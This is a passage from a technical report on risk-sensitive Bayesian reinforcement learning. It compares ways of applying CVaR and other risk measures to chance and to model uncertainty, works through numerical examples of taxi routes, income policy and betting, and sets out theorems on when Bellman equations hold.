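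Engineers debated this earlier. Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen asked in the title of a 2009 article whether the choice between "aleatory" and "epistemic" matters. As Chabridon (2020) summarizes their answer, the classification is more the analyst's choice than a matter of nature, but it is useful because it identifies the uncertainty that one could reduce in the near term and makes the analysis more transparent to decision-makers. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) similarly calls the boundary a decision about where to stop refining the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) largely agrees but sets a limit, since some randomness is part of fundamental physical theory and no richer model would remove it. Few reinforcement learning problems are modeled in enough detail to approach that limit.

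Analysts often separate the two sources in a simulation by drawing the epistemic variables in an outer loop and the aleatory ones in an inner loop, then reporting how the result varies across the outer loop. *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* does this for the probability of a leak, which depends on a time to initiation and a growth rate. Putting one variable or the other in the outer loop gave the same mean but very different bounds. The bounds reflected whichever variable the analyst had labelled epistemic, so neither pair was a true confidence interval for the leak probability.

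Still, the labels aren't arbitrary, because the two designers' models make different predictions about repeated trips. If the company makes 100 trips on one day, they all face the same traffic, and the standard deviation of the average return is 1.52. The model without traffic wrongly treats the trips as independent and gives 0.3. The records could reveal this error, because two trips in a row both fail 3.25% of the time if they share the day's traffic, but 1% of the time if they are independent. If the company instead makes one trip a day for 100 days, and each day's traffic is independent of the last, the simpler model's figure of 0.3 is correct. The designer therefore has to decide which conditions will stay the same over the period for which the risk matters. For a taxi service that faces new traffic each day, model uncertainty affects all of a day's trips in the same way but averages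 out over a year.

A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti supports this reply. *It's all in your head* (2026) treats every probability as a degree of belief, even when the cause is a random process, and uses the theorem to connect such beliefs with chances. Suppose an agent regards a potentially endless series of successes and failures as exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect the probability of the series. Its beliefs then have the same form as if each outcome were drawn independently with an unknown long-run failure rate. One can therefore split the variance without deciding whether chance exists in nature. The epistemic part is the variance that would remain in the average return after endless repetition, and it depends on the agent's beliefs about the series.

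### When "epistemic" and "reducible" come apart

A different complaint is that researchers use two words for more than two quantities. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), Bickford Smith and colleagues find that "aleatoric" may refer to the randomness of the training data, the randomness of the test data, the average uncertainty within the candidate models, or the uncertainty that would remain after infinite data. These quantities can all differ. They propose starting from a decision and a loss function, and defining uncertainty as the loss the agent expects from its best action. If the task is to predict the return and the loss is the squared error, this uncertainty is the variance of the return. The reducible part is the expected fall in uncertainty after unlimited new data, which depends on the loss, the learning method and the data collection method.

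Option C's epistemic variance of 2.25 is the agent's forecast of how much the variance will fall if it runs C forever, but the actual change will be different. If the failure rate is 0.05, the variance falls from 9 to 4.75, and if it is 0.55, the variance rises to 24.75. The forecast is right on average only if the agent's beliefs are right. In simulations with simple models, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that a widely used estimate of this kind, based on entropy instead of variance, could be far from the true long-run reduction when there was little data. They recommend replacing the aleatoric-epistemic view altogether. This seems to go further than necessary for returns in an MDP with a stated prior, since the law of total variance defines both terms exactly, but their warning against treating the epistemic term as a measured quantity still applies.

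How data are collected can matter more than how much is collected. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case of pure model uncertainty that no amount of data from the usual source reduces, but a single observation of another kind removes. For example, a company that runs only option A may record a million episodes without learning anything about option B, although one episode of B would settle the question. Likewise, more hospital records from doctors who never give a treatment don't show what the treatment would do. In this report, calling epistemic uncertainty reducible means that data bearing on the unknown can reduce it.

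Researchers don't agree on which beliefs count as the most uncertain. *Position* (2025), a critique aimed at language-model agents, contrasts definitions based on disagreement between models with definitions under which uncertainty shrinks as fewer models remain possible. Under a disagreement measure such as variance, option B has the most uncertainty possible when returns are either 0 or 10 and the mean is 9. Under the other kind of definition, B's agent is less uncertain than an agent that considers every failure rate between 0 and 1 possible, because only two models remain possible for B. Variance is the relevant measure for questions about the average return over many episodes, because it determines the spread in the table of repeated runs.

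None of these definitions covers the possibility that every model being considered is wrong. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* treats this as a third kind of uncertainty, called ontological, and notes that Bayesian averaging covers only the models someone has specified. Suppose that option C fails at a rate of 0.2, which the agent's prior rules out. As episodes accumulate, the posterior settles on 0.05, the better fit of the two available rates. The epistemic variance goes to zero and the agent expects an average return of 9.5, while the true average is 8. The computed split doesn't reveal the error, but comparing the model's predictions with the observed failures would, since one episode in five fails and the model predicts one in twenty.

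## Where the risk measure can be applied

An agent that knows how much of its uncertainty comes from chance and how much from the model still has to decide how cautious to be about each. Options A, B and C from the previous section each return 10 on success and 0 on failure, and each fails with an overall probability of 0.1. The failures come from luck in A, from ignorance of the model in B and from both in C. Risk-averse agents may rank the three differently, depending on where in the calculation they apply the risk measure.

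### Five objectives

The expected return under the posterior combines an inner average over chance within each model $M$ with an outer average over the models. An agent can replace the inner average, the outer average or both with a risk measure $\rho$. It can also apply $\rho$ once to the overall distribution of the return, which mixes chance and model uncertainty. The table lists the resulting objectives and their values when every risk measure is CVaR at a tail level of 0.2. In the table, $\rho_M$ denotes a risk measure over the posterior.

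| Objective | Formula | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | $\mathbb{E}_M[\mathbb{E}[G\mid M]]$ | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Risk over models | $\rho_M(\mathbb{E}[G\mid M])$ | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Average within-model risk | $\mathbb{E}_M[\rho(G\mid M)]$ | 5 | 9 | 6.75 |
| Marginal risk | $\rho(G)$ | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Two-layer risk | $\rho_M(\rho(G\mid M))$ | 5 | 5 | 3.75 |

Option C's favourable model has a posterior probability of 0.9, a failure rate of 0.05 and a mean return of 9.5. Its unfavourable model has a posterior probability of 0.1, a failure rate of 0.55 and a mean return of 4.5. The worst fifth of the posterior contains all 0.1 of the unfavourable model's probability and 0.1 of the favourable model's. Risk over models is the average of the mean returns in that fifth, (0.1 × 4.5 + 0.1 × 9.5)/0.2 = 7.

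In the favourable model, the worst fifth of episodes contains all the failures (0.05) and some successes (0.15), so the CVaR is 0.15 × 10/0.2 = 7.5. In the unfavourable model, the worst fifth contains only failures, so the CVaR is 0. The posterior average of these two values is 0.9 × 7.5 = 6.75, and their CVaR over the posterior is (0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 7.5)/0.2 = 3.75. Marginal risk depends only on the overall failure probability, which is 0.1. Failures therefore make up half of the worst fifth, and the CVaR is 5.

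Because each episode here has a single step, applying $\rho$ once to the whole return is the same as applying it at every step, and it does not yet matter whether the model stays fixed.

### What each objective asks for

The posterior mean suits someone who cares only about the average outcome over everything they do not know. It is the usual objective of Bayesian reinforcement learning, and the Bayes-adaptive planner maximises it. By this standard, all three options are as good as a certain return of 9.

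Risk over models suits someone who will run a policy so often that good and bad luck cancel, but who worries that the long-run average may turn out lower than expected. Researchers have proposed many versions of this objective, and *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* shows that they differ only in the choice of $\rho_M$. Delage and Mannor used VaR in 2010, which gives the percentile criterion. Lobo and colleagues (2020) and Lin and colleagues (2022) used CVaR, and Russel and colleagues (2020) used entropic risk. Robust MDPs take the worst model in the set, and a plain mean leads back to the posterior mean. The choice matters a great deal even for our three options:

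| Measure over models | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR at 0.2 | 9 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Entropic risk with θ = 0.1 | 9 | 8.41 | 8.87 |
| CVaR at 0.2 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Worst model | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |

B is the best option under VaR at 0.2, because its unfavourable model has a probability of 0.1, which is too low to affect the 0.2-quantile. At a tail level of 0.1 or lower, B's value drops from 10 to 0.

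Leaving chance out of the risk measure is most reasonable where there is little of it. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of autonomous driving systems, which they regard as nearly deterministic, with most of the uncertainty due to a lack of information. They apply both an exponential utility and CVaR to the expected return of each model. They describe the CVaR version as maximising performance in the least likely models, which is misleading because their formula selects the models with the lowest expected return, and those may be quite likely.

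*Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) applies a coherent risk measure over the posterior to any loss that is a convex function of how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. This includes the ordinary sum of costs, for which the function is linear.

The weakness of applying the risk measure only over models is that option A scores the same as a certain 9, even though it fails one time in ten. Hau and colleagues object that being cautious about the model but indifferent to chance can be problematic. A company that will run the policy only once gets no protection against bad luck from this approach.

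Average within-model risk has the opposite weakness. It suits someone who fears bad luck but is content with an average over the possible models. Option B scores 9, although there is a one-in-ten chance that it will never succeed. Option C scores more than A, although their odds in a single episode are the same. Hardly anyone sets out to maximise this quantity, but a method can do so unintentionally. Eriksson, Basu and colleagues (2021) prove in *SENTINEL* that adding an aleatoric risk to an epistemic risk, as they define the terms, amounts to averaging the within-model risk over the posterior. Their theorem doesn't apply to all sums. Clements and colleagues (2019), for example, weighted the aleatoric and epistemic variances separately, and a larger weight on the epistemic variance counts against B. Eriksson and colleagues object to that method for a different reason, which is that variance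 is not a coherent risk measure.

Utility functions are a second source of confusion. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis propose to take the expected utility of the return in each model and average it over the posterior, and they call the result sensitive only to chance. But an average of expectations is just the overall expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}_M\big[\mathbb{E}[U(G)\mid M]\big]=\mathbb{E}[U(G)].$$

For A, B and C, the expected utility averaged over models is 0.9 U(10) + 0.1 U(0) for any utility function $U$, so the proposal is a form of marginal risk. To obtain the average within-model risk, the agent would have to convert the expected utility in each model back into an equivalent certain return before averaging. With entropic risk at θ = 0.1, option C's two models are equivalent to certain returns of 9.18 and 3.35, with a probability-weighted average of 8.59. The marginal entropic risk is 8.41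 for all three options.

Marginal risk suits someone who wants to avoid a bad outcome in the next episode and doesn't care what causes it. Rigter and colleagues proposed it in 2021 for the Bayes-adaptive MDP, using the CVaR of the total return. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) applies the same idea at each step to policies learned from a fixed data set. Marginal risk gives options A, B and C the same value at every risk level.

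Two-layer risk suits someone who wants to limit the damage from bad luck even if the model turns out to be unfavourable. Eriksson and colleagues, who call it composite risk, allow different measures for the two layers and prove that the combination is coherent if both measures are. Hau and colleagues use the same measure in both layers. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2026) uses separate inner and outer measures and applies the pair again at every step.

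Marginal and two-layer risk are equal for entropic risk with the same θ in both layers. Hau and colleagues show that entropic risk has a tower property, so the entropic risk of the within-model entropic risks equals the entropic risk of the marginal distribution. In option C, the outer layer combines the within-model values 9.18 and 3.35 into 8.41, which is also the marginal value. CVaR lacks this property, so C's marginal CVaR is 5 while its two-layer CVaR is 3.75.

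### One budget for bad models and bad luck

At first sight, marginal CVaR seems too crude to protect against two different sources of uncertainty. Rigter and colleagues show in their 2021 paper how it does so. They start from the dual form of CVaR, whose adversary may make no outcome more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely. When the model is unknown, the adversary can make bad outcomes likelier in two ways. It can multiply the probability of a model $M$ by a factor $\delta(M)$, and it can multiply the probability of a transition within that model by a factor $\xi_M$. Their Proposition 1 states that

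$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(G)=\min_{\delta,\,\xi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta,\xi}[G]\quad\text{with}\quad\delta(M)\prod_t\xi_M(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\le\frac1\alpha$$

for every model and every possible history. The changed probabilities must still sum to 1, both over the models and over the next states within each model.

The adversary can make both models and histories more likely, but the two factors multiply, and with $\alpha=0.2$ their product can be at most 5. If the adversary makes a model three times as likely, it can make a history within that model at most 5/3 times as likely. Against option A, it applies the full factor of 5 to chance outcomes within the model, which raises the failure rate from 0.1 to 0.5. Against B, it applies the full factor to the unfavourable model, whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

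Against C, the adversary needs to change both the model probabilities and the failure rates. One optimal choice triples the probability of the unfavourable model, from 0.1 to 0.3, and multiplies that model's failure rate by 5/3, from 0.55 to 0.92. The favourable model's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.7, a factor of 0.78, so the adversary can multiply its failure rate by 5/0.78, from 0.05 to 0.32. The overall failure probability is 0.3 × 0.92 + 0.7 × 0.32 = 0.5, which gives a mean return of 5, as in the table.

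The equality requires the factor $\xi_M(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ to be able to depend on the earlier history as well as the current transition, although the notation shows only the transition. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin twice and receives 1 for each head, and the state does not record the first toss. The worst half of cases consists of two tails and half of the cases with one head, so CVaR at 0.5 is 0.5. An adversary that has to bias both tosses equally can multiply the probability of tails by at most $\sqrt2$, since two tails in a row would otherwise exceed the budget of 2. The mean return is then 0.59. To reach 0.5, the adversary must bias the second toss according to the result of the first.

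### How the levels compare

Two-layer CVaR also has an adversary, but one with two separate budgets. Let $\alpha$ be the inner tail level and $\beta$ the outer one. The adversary may multiply the probability of a model by up to $1/\beta$ and, independently, the probability of any history within the model by up to $1/\alpha$. Together, the two changes multiply a history's probability by at most $1/(\alpha\beta)$. Everything this adversary can do is therefore also open to the adversary of marginal CVaR at level $\alpha\beta$, which has other choices besides. Since each adversary picks the lowest mean it can reach,

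$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha\beta}(G)\ \le\ \text{CVaR}_{\beta}^{M}\big(\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(G\mid M)\big),$$

where the superscript $M$ marks the CVaR over the posterior.

In option C with both levels at 0.2, the two-layer adversary raises the unfavourable model's probability from 0.1 to 0.5 and makes failure certain within it. It also raises the favourable model's failure rate from 0.05 to 0.25. The overall failure probability is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, which gives the mean of 3.75. Failures in the unfavourable model become about nine times as likely, more than the marginal adversary's budget of 5 at level 0.2 allows. At level 0.04 that budget is 25, enough to make all episodes fail, so the marginal CVaR is 0 and the inequality holds with a large gap.

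Risk over models corresponds to an adversary that can change only the models' probabilities, and average within-model risk to one that can change only the probabilities of outcomes within each model. The adversary for marginal CVaR at the same level can make either kind of change, so by the same reasoning marginal CVaR is never higher than the other two objectives. In the table of objectives, option C has a marginal CVaR of 5, compared with 7 and 6.75 for the other two.

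Two-layer CVaR with both levels at 0.2 can be less cautious than marginal CVaR at 0.2. Suppose that success gives a reward of 10 and failure gives 0, and that option D has a failure rate of 0.1 with probability 0.9 and always fails with probability 0.1. Its overall failure probability is 0.19, so failures make up almost all of the worst fifth of cases, and the marginal CVaR is only 0.01 × 10/0.2 = 0.5. The within-model CVaRs are 5 and 0, and their CVaR over the posterior is 2.5. The two-layer adversary can do less damage here because it faces separate limits on how much it can reweight the models and the outcomes within each model, while the marginal adversary can move probability directly to failures under any model. A reader comparing two papers that use "CVaR at 0.2" therefore needs to know where each applies the measure to tell which policy is more cautious.

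Eriksson and colleagues compared the objectives numerically on mixtures of 100 normal distributions with random weights, means and variances. They used the CVaR of the mixture, which is the marginal CVaR, as the benchmark. Over 100 runs, the average within-model CVaR understated the risk, especially at tail levels of 0.5 or less, while the two-layer CVaR came closer. The understatement was inevitable, given the adversaries' powers. The two-layer CVaR's closer match is a weak argument for using two layers, because an agent can compute the marginal CVaR directly from samples of the mixture.

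### The case for separate layers

Han and colleagues offer a better argument, using the example of a policymaker who wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% of earners. The policymaker doesn't know the exact income distribution but has a prior over the possibilities. One approach combines both kinds of uncertainty and maximises the CVaR of a randomly drawn income at level 0.05. The other takes the CVaR at level 0.05 within each possible distribution, then takes the CVaR of those results at level 0.5 over the prior.

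Suppose there are two equally likely distributions. Under policy X, each of the poorest 5% earns 12,000 in one distribution and 6,000 in the other. Under policy Y, each of them earns 8,500 in both. Everyone else earns more than 30,000 in both distributions, whichever policy is used. In the mixture, half of the poorest 5% under policy X come from each distribution, so the marginal CVaR is 9,000 for X and 8,500 for Y, and X is better under the marginal objective. The two-layer value is 6,000 for X and 8,500 for Y, so Y is better under the two-layer objective.

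Han and colleagues interpret the marginal value as the income of the poorest 5% as the policymaker perceives it, and regard the two-layer objective as fairer and more rational. Each possible distribution has a real poorest 5%, but the poorest 5% of the mixture aren't a group of people who will actually exist. They also describe the outer layer as covering the half of scenarios where the policymaker's knowledge is most inaccurate. As with Eriksson and Dimitrakakis's CVaR, that description isn't quite right, because the measure selects the scenarios with the worst incomes, however accurate the policymaker's beliefs are.

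The comparison is not entirely fair, because the two-layer version uses the same inner level as the marginal objective and adds caution about the distribution. The product of the two-layer version's levels is 0.025, and the marginal CVaR at that level is also 6,000 for X and 8,500 for Y, so both objectives rank the policies the same way. A sceptic could say that the policymaker needed a smaller tail level rather than a second layer.

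The sceptic's objection fails for options A, B and C, because a marginal measure cannot separate them at any level. With two layers, a company can choose which source of uncertainty to guard against more strongly. The table shows the effect of relaxing either level from 0.2 to 0.5.

| Inner level (luck) | Outer level (model) | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 5 | 5 | 3.75 |
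| 0.2 | 0.5 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 8 | 5 | 4.5 |

A company that can insure itself against bad luck but not against a bad model might choose the last row and prefer A. It might also want extra caution in the outer layer alone if it distrusts its posterior, for example because the prior was a guess.

Marginal risk can also be surprisingly insensitive to the smaller of two sources. Rigter and colleagues work out in their 2022 paper what happens when chance is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma_A$ in every model, and the models' means are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma_E$. They derive the result for the value of the next state, but it holds equally for a one-step return with mean $\mu$:

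$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(G)=\mu-c_\alpha\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_E^2},$$

where $c_\alpha$ depends only on the level and is about 1.40 at $\alpha=0.2$. For two-layer CVaR with both levels at $\alpha$, the deduction is $c_\alpha(\sigma_A+\sigma_E)$. Suppose that $\sigma_A=4$. Raising $\sigma_E$ from 0 to 1 increases the marginal deduction from 5.60 to only 5.77, but it increases the two-layer deduction from 5.60 to 7.00. An agent in a noisy environment that optimises marginal CVaR thus has little reason to avoid moderate errors in the model. That may be fine for one episode, but it can be expensive over a thousand, since the errors don't cancel.

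### The case for one measure

The simplest argument for marginal risk is that it requires only one number. A company may be able to say that it cares about the worst 5% of trips. It will find it harder to choose the worst 5% of trips under the worst 20% of traffic models, and harder still to explain why it chose 20%. Rigter and colleagues also point out in their 2022 paper that earlier risk-averse methods for fixed data sets used one technique to avoid actions that the data don't cover and another to avoid unlucky outcomes, while a single risk measure can do both.

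Rigter and colleagues illustrate this with a one-step problem in which the reward equals the next state and an ensemble of neural networks represents the possible models. Maximising the mean leads to an action outside the data, because the networks wrongly predict high rewards there. Among actions that the data cover, 0.4 has the highest mean, but its outcomes vary widely. The CVaR at 0.1 of the mixture is low for the action outside the data, where the networks disagree, and higher for the steadier action −0.35 than for 0.4. An agent that maximises this CVaR therefore avoids both uncertain models and widely varying outcomes without distinguishing between them. However, they suggest composite risk as future work, for cases where one wants to adjust the aversion to each source separately.

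A more philosophical argument against two-layer CVaR concerns an agent that will run only one episode. For this agent, options A and C offer the same chances of 10 and 0, but two-layer CVaR values A at 5 and C at 3.75. An agent that follows it would therefore sacrifice up to 1.25 in reward to exchange C for A. It is hard to see what the agent would gain, because the exchange doesn't change the probability of any outcome.

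Many people have such preferences. In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, people would rather bet on an urn with a known mix of colours than on one with an unknown mix, whichever colour they bet on. Economists call this ambiguity aversion, and *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* uses the term for its general framework. But people's preferences don't settle whether an agent should be averse to ambiguity.

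Two-layer risk also depends on how the designer divides chance from model uncertainty. For the two designers who described the same road differently, a single trip has a two-layer value of 5 under option A and 3.75 under option C, but a marginal value of 5 under both. Marginal CVaR is law-invariant, meaning it depends only on the distribution of the return. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* notes that measures without this property behave in less interpretable ways.

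Defenders of layers can reply that the designers' models do differ over many trips, as the previous section showed. This is true, but marginal risk can take it into account if the agent applies it to the return over the whole period. For a policy that the company runs repeatedly in the same environment, the CVaR at 0.2 of the average return is approximately:

| Option | 1 episode | 100 episodes | In the limit |
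|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 8.6 | 9 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 6.8 | 7 |

The last column is identical to risk over models because chance averages out in the long run, leaving only the risk from not knowing which model is true. Marginal risk for one episode and risk over models are therefore the same objective applied to periods of different length.

The choice between one layer of risk and two also depends largely on whose losses count and how many episodes share the same unknown model. Suppose a taxi company makes thousands of trips under one unknown model and cares about the fifth of its passengers who get the worst service. With option C, their average return will be close to 7.5 if the favourable model is true and 0 if the unfavourable one is. The company doesn't know which is true, and the CVaR at 0.2 of this uncertain average is 3.75, the two-layer value. The policymaker is in the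 same position, because everyone's income comes from one unknown distribution and the poorest 5% are real people. For one passenger about to take one trip, the relevant figure is the marginal value of 5.

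## Optimising against model uncertainty alone

A company that runs one policy for a long time in an unknown environment has reason to maximise the risk measure over models, $\rho_M(\mathbb{E}[G\mid M])$, because luck averages out over many episodes. Calculating this for options A, B and C took one line of arithmetic because each episode had a single step. With many steps, the agent has to search for the best policy, and the Bellman equation, the usual tool for this, fails for almost every risk measure.

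### Static and resampled models

*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* illustrates the problem with two states and one action. In the first state, Start, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step. It stays there with probability $X$ and otherwise moves to the second state, End, where it receives nothing more. The agent doesn't know $X$ and considers all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. The discount factor is 1/2.

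In a static model, the unknown $X$ keeps one value for the whole episode. In a resampled model, $X$ is drawn independently from the same distribution at every step.

Take the static model first. If the agent knew $X$, the value of Start would satisfy $v=1+\tfrac12Xv$, so $v(X)=1/(1-X/2)$. The average over the agent's beliefs is

$$\int_0^1\frac{1}{1-x/2}\,dx=2\log2\approx1.386.$$

A value function should satisfy its own Bellman equation. Substituting 1.386 into the right-hand side, with the average probability of staying, gives $1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\cdot1.386\approx1.347$, so 1.386 is not a solution. The solution is 4/3, which is the value of Start in the resampled model.

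The recursion fails for the static model because it multiplies the average of $X$ by the average of $v(X)$, although the two rise together. When $X$ is high, the agent is more likely to stay and also gains more from staying. The average of the product $X\,v(X)$ is 0.773, while the product of the averages is 0.693. Half of this difference, after discounting, accounts for the missing 0.04.

Staying in Start is also evidence about $X$. The probability of staying twice is 1/3 in the static model and 1/4 in the resampled one, for the same reason that jams cluster in the Bayes-adaptive MDP. After one stay, the mean of $X$ rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and the value of Start rises to 1.545. The recursion works with this updated value, since $1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\cdot1.545\approx1.386$, but the value now depends on the agent's belief as well as its state.

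A static model suits a lasting fact, such as how patients respond to a drug, while resampling suits conditions that change from step to step. The choice also affects how hard the problem is. Maximising the posterior mean with a static model is NP-hard, even with two equally likely models, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. With resampled models, ordinary dynamic programming solves the problem efficiently because only the average transition probabilities matter.

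### Which risk measures allow a Bellman equation

Two theorems in the same 2026 work establish whether any risk measure other than the mean works for a static model. They cover problems with finitely many states and actions, known rewards and a discount factor below 1. The agent's beliefs about different states must be independent, and any mixture of two possible models must also be possible. The risk measure must be law-invariant, meaning that it depends only on the distribution, and it must not give every distribution the same value. The table lists the measures for which the Bellman equation over plain states holds in every such problem.

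| Further assumption | Static model | Resampled model |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone: a return that is never worse has at least as high a risk value (Theorem 4.4) | Worst case, best case | Worst case, best case, mean |
| Continuous: a small change in the quantiles changes the risk value only a little (Theorem 4.5) | None | Mean |

The list is the same whether the equation evaluates a given policy or finds the best one. It does not include VaR, CVaR, entropic risk or EVaR, all of which are monotone and law-invariant.

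The qualification "in every such problem" is important because VaR at 0.2 does work in some problems, such as the two-state example. The 0.2-quantile of $X$ is 0.2, so the static value is 1/(1 − 0.1) = 1.11, and the Bellman step returns the same value, $1+\tfrac12\cdot0.2\cdot1.11=1.11$. VaR works here because a single unknown determines everything, so the model at the 0.2-quantile is the same at every step. With several unknowns, the model at that quantile is no longer the same at every step.

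The proof begins with a small MDP whose transitions force three properties on any measure that satisfies the Bellman equation. The risk value of a constant must be the constant itself. Multiplying a return by a positive number must multiply its risk value by the same number, which excludes entropic risk. The risk value of a sum of independent variables must be the sum of their risk values, which excludes CVaR and VaR. For example, a variable that is uniform between 0 and 1 has a CVaR at 0.2 of 0.1, but the sum of two independent copies has a CVaR of 0.42 rather than 0.2.

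In a 2024 economics paper, Xiaosheng Mu and colleagues proved that every monotone measure that is additive for independent variables is a weighted average of entropic risks with different parameters, which can be negative or infinite. Rescaling the return changes every finite, non-zero parameter, as it did when the taxi company changed its unit. A measure that scales with the return can therefore put weight only on the parameters that rescaling leaves unchanged, which correspond to the worst case, the mean and the best case.

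The last step rules out blends of these three. Suppose the agent must pass through two successive states to reach a reward, with independent unknown probabilities $X$ and $Z$. The value computed directly depends on $\rho(XZ)$, while the Bellman equation gives $\rho(X)\rho(Z)$, so the two must be equal. Let $X$ and $Z$ be uniform between 0 and 1, and let $\rho$ put weight $w$ on the mean and the rest on the worst case. Then $\rho(X)\rho(Z)=w^2/4$ and $\rho(XZ)=w/4$, which are equal only if $w$ is 0 or 1. A similar argument rules out blends that include the best case. Only the three pure measures remain, and the two-state example eliminates the mean for static models.

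Theorem 4.5 has a shorter proof. Additivity and scaling imply that a variable has the same risk value as the average of many independent copies of it. That average approaches the mean, so a continuous measure must equal the mean.

Optimising for the worst possible model is of little use to an agent with a Dirichlet posterior, because the posterior never excludes any probability vector. After a hundred trips with only ten jams, the worst model is still one in which the road is always jammed. For the worst case to be useful, the designer must first restrict the posterior to a set of plausible models, as in robust MDPs built from a posterior.

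The theorems leave three options. The agent can add information to the state, such as its belief. It can apply the risk measure at every step instead of once, which gives up law-invariance for the total return. Or it can adjust the policy directly by gradient steps, without a Bellman equation.

### The Bayesian-risk MDP

The second approach leads to the Bayesian-risk MDP, which Lin, Ren and Zhou (2021), in *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, introduced for problems with a fixed number of steps. They treat the posterior as part of the state and update it inside the plan, as in a Bayes-adaptive MDP, but replace the average over the posterior with a risk measure. For endless discounted problems, Wang and Zhou use a simpler version in which the posterior stays the same throughout the calculation. With known rewards, its Bellman equation is

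$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,\rho_M\Big(\sum_{s'}P_M(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big)\Big].$$

The inner sum is the average next value under one model, and $\rho_M$ is the risk measure over the posterior. If the rewards are unknown too, they go inside $\rho_M$. Written out over time, the equation contains a new, independent draw from the posterior at every step, so it describes resampled models.

The equation has exactly one solution because its right-hand side is a contraction. Suppose two guesses at $V$ differ by at most $d$ in every state. Their average next values then differ by at most $d$ in every model. A monotone measure that passes added constants through unchanged can't enlarge this gap, and discounting shrinks it to at most $\gamma d$. Repeating the calculation therefore brings any two guesses together.

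A single backup, meaning one evaluation of the right-hand side, illustrates the calculation. After ten trips, the taxi's posterior for the central road is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 8, 3 and 2. Suppose that the current values of the next states are 10 for clear, 6 for slow and 0 for jammed, that the reward for entering the road is −1, and that $\gamma=0.9$. Five draws from the posterior might look like this:

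| Draw | Clear | Slow | Jammed | Average next value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 8.2 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 7.0 |

The mean of the last column is 7.52, so a risk-neutral agent values the central road at −1 + 0.9 × 7.52 = 5.77. CVaR at 0.4 averages the two lowest entries, 6.2 and 7.0, which gives 6.6 and a value of 4.94. CVaR lowers a road's value here only if its average next value differs between draws. If entering the ring road also gives a reward of −1 and its average next value is known to be 6.8, it is worth 5.12, so the risk-neutral agent takes the central road and the CVaR agent takes the ring road.

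Value iteration with this backup works as it does in an ordinary MDP. The agent draws $N$ probability vectors from the posterior for each state and action at the start, and reuses them in every pass.

With $\gamma=0.9$, 44 passes reduce any initial error by a factor of 100. A strict tail level needs many draws, since the worst 5% of ten draws is half of one draw. Each backup uses the posterior for only one state and action, so the agent never has to assemble a complete model. But this also means the calculation ignores any link between one road and the next, even one the designer put into the prior.

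Lin and colleagues tested their version on a gambler who bets 0, 1, 2, 3 or 5 in each of six rounds. A win pays twice the stake and a loss costs the stake. The gambler doesn't know the probability of winning but has records of ten earlier bets. Lin and colleagues generated 100 such data sets, computed a policy from each, and evaluated it under the true probability. The last row of the table is the expected gain from always betting 5.

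| Method | Mean gain (variance), win probability 0.45 | Mean gain (variance), win probability 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian-risk MDP, CVaR at 0.6 | 8.82 (9.92) | 17.83 (8.24) |
| Observed frequency treated as true | 6.30 (26.46) | 17.95 (34.22) |
| Bayesian-risk MDP, worst case | 2.38 (7.02) | 4.25 (4.49) |
| Distributionally robust MDP | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Best possible | 10.5 | 19.5 |

The variances measure how much a policy's quality depends on the data set it came from. At a win probability of 0.45, the policy that takes the observed win frequency as the true probability did not bet in 40 of the 100 data sets, because the frequency there was below the break-even point of 1/3. Its result was 0 in those 40 and 10.5 in the other 60, which gives a variance of exactly 26.46. The robust method never bets, so its variance is 0.

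The Bayesian-risk gambler may also begin by not betting, but it updates its posterior during the six rounds and can start betting later. The comparison therefore does not separate the benefit of caution from the benefit of learning. Lin and colleagues could have separated them by including a risk-neutral Bayes-adaptive gambler, but they did not. With 100 recorded bets, the Bayesian-risk gambler no longer has the higher mean gain, earning 9.26 against 9.45 for the gambler that uses the observed frequency.

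Keeping the posterior in the state takes a lot of computation. The exact calculation took 66 seconds for the betting problem and 49 minutes for a six-stage inventory problem. Lin and colleagues also propose an approximation that keeps only one function of the unknown parameter for each action and tunes the CVaR thresholds by gradient descent. It took 5 seconds for the betting problem and just under 4 minutes for the inventory problem, but its policies were slightly worse on average, and its error has no guaranteed bound.

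### What a tail level means when it applies at every step

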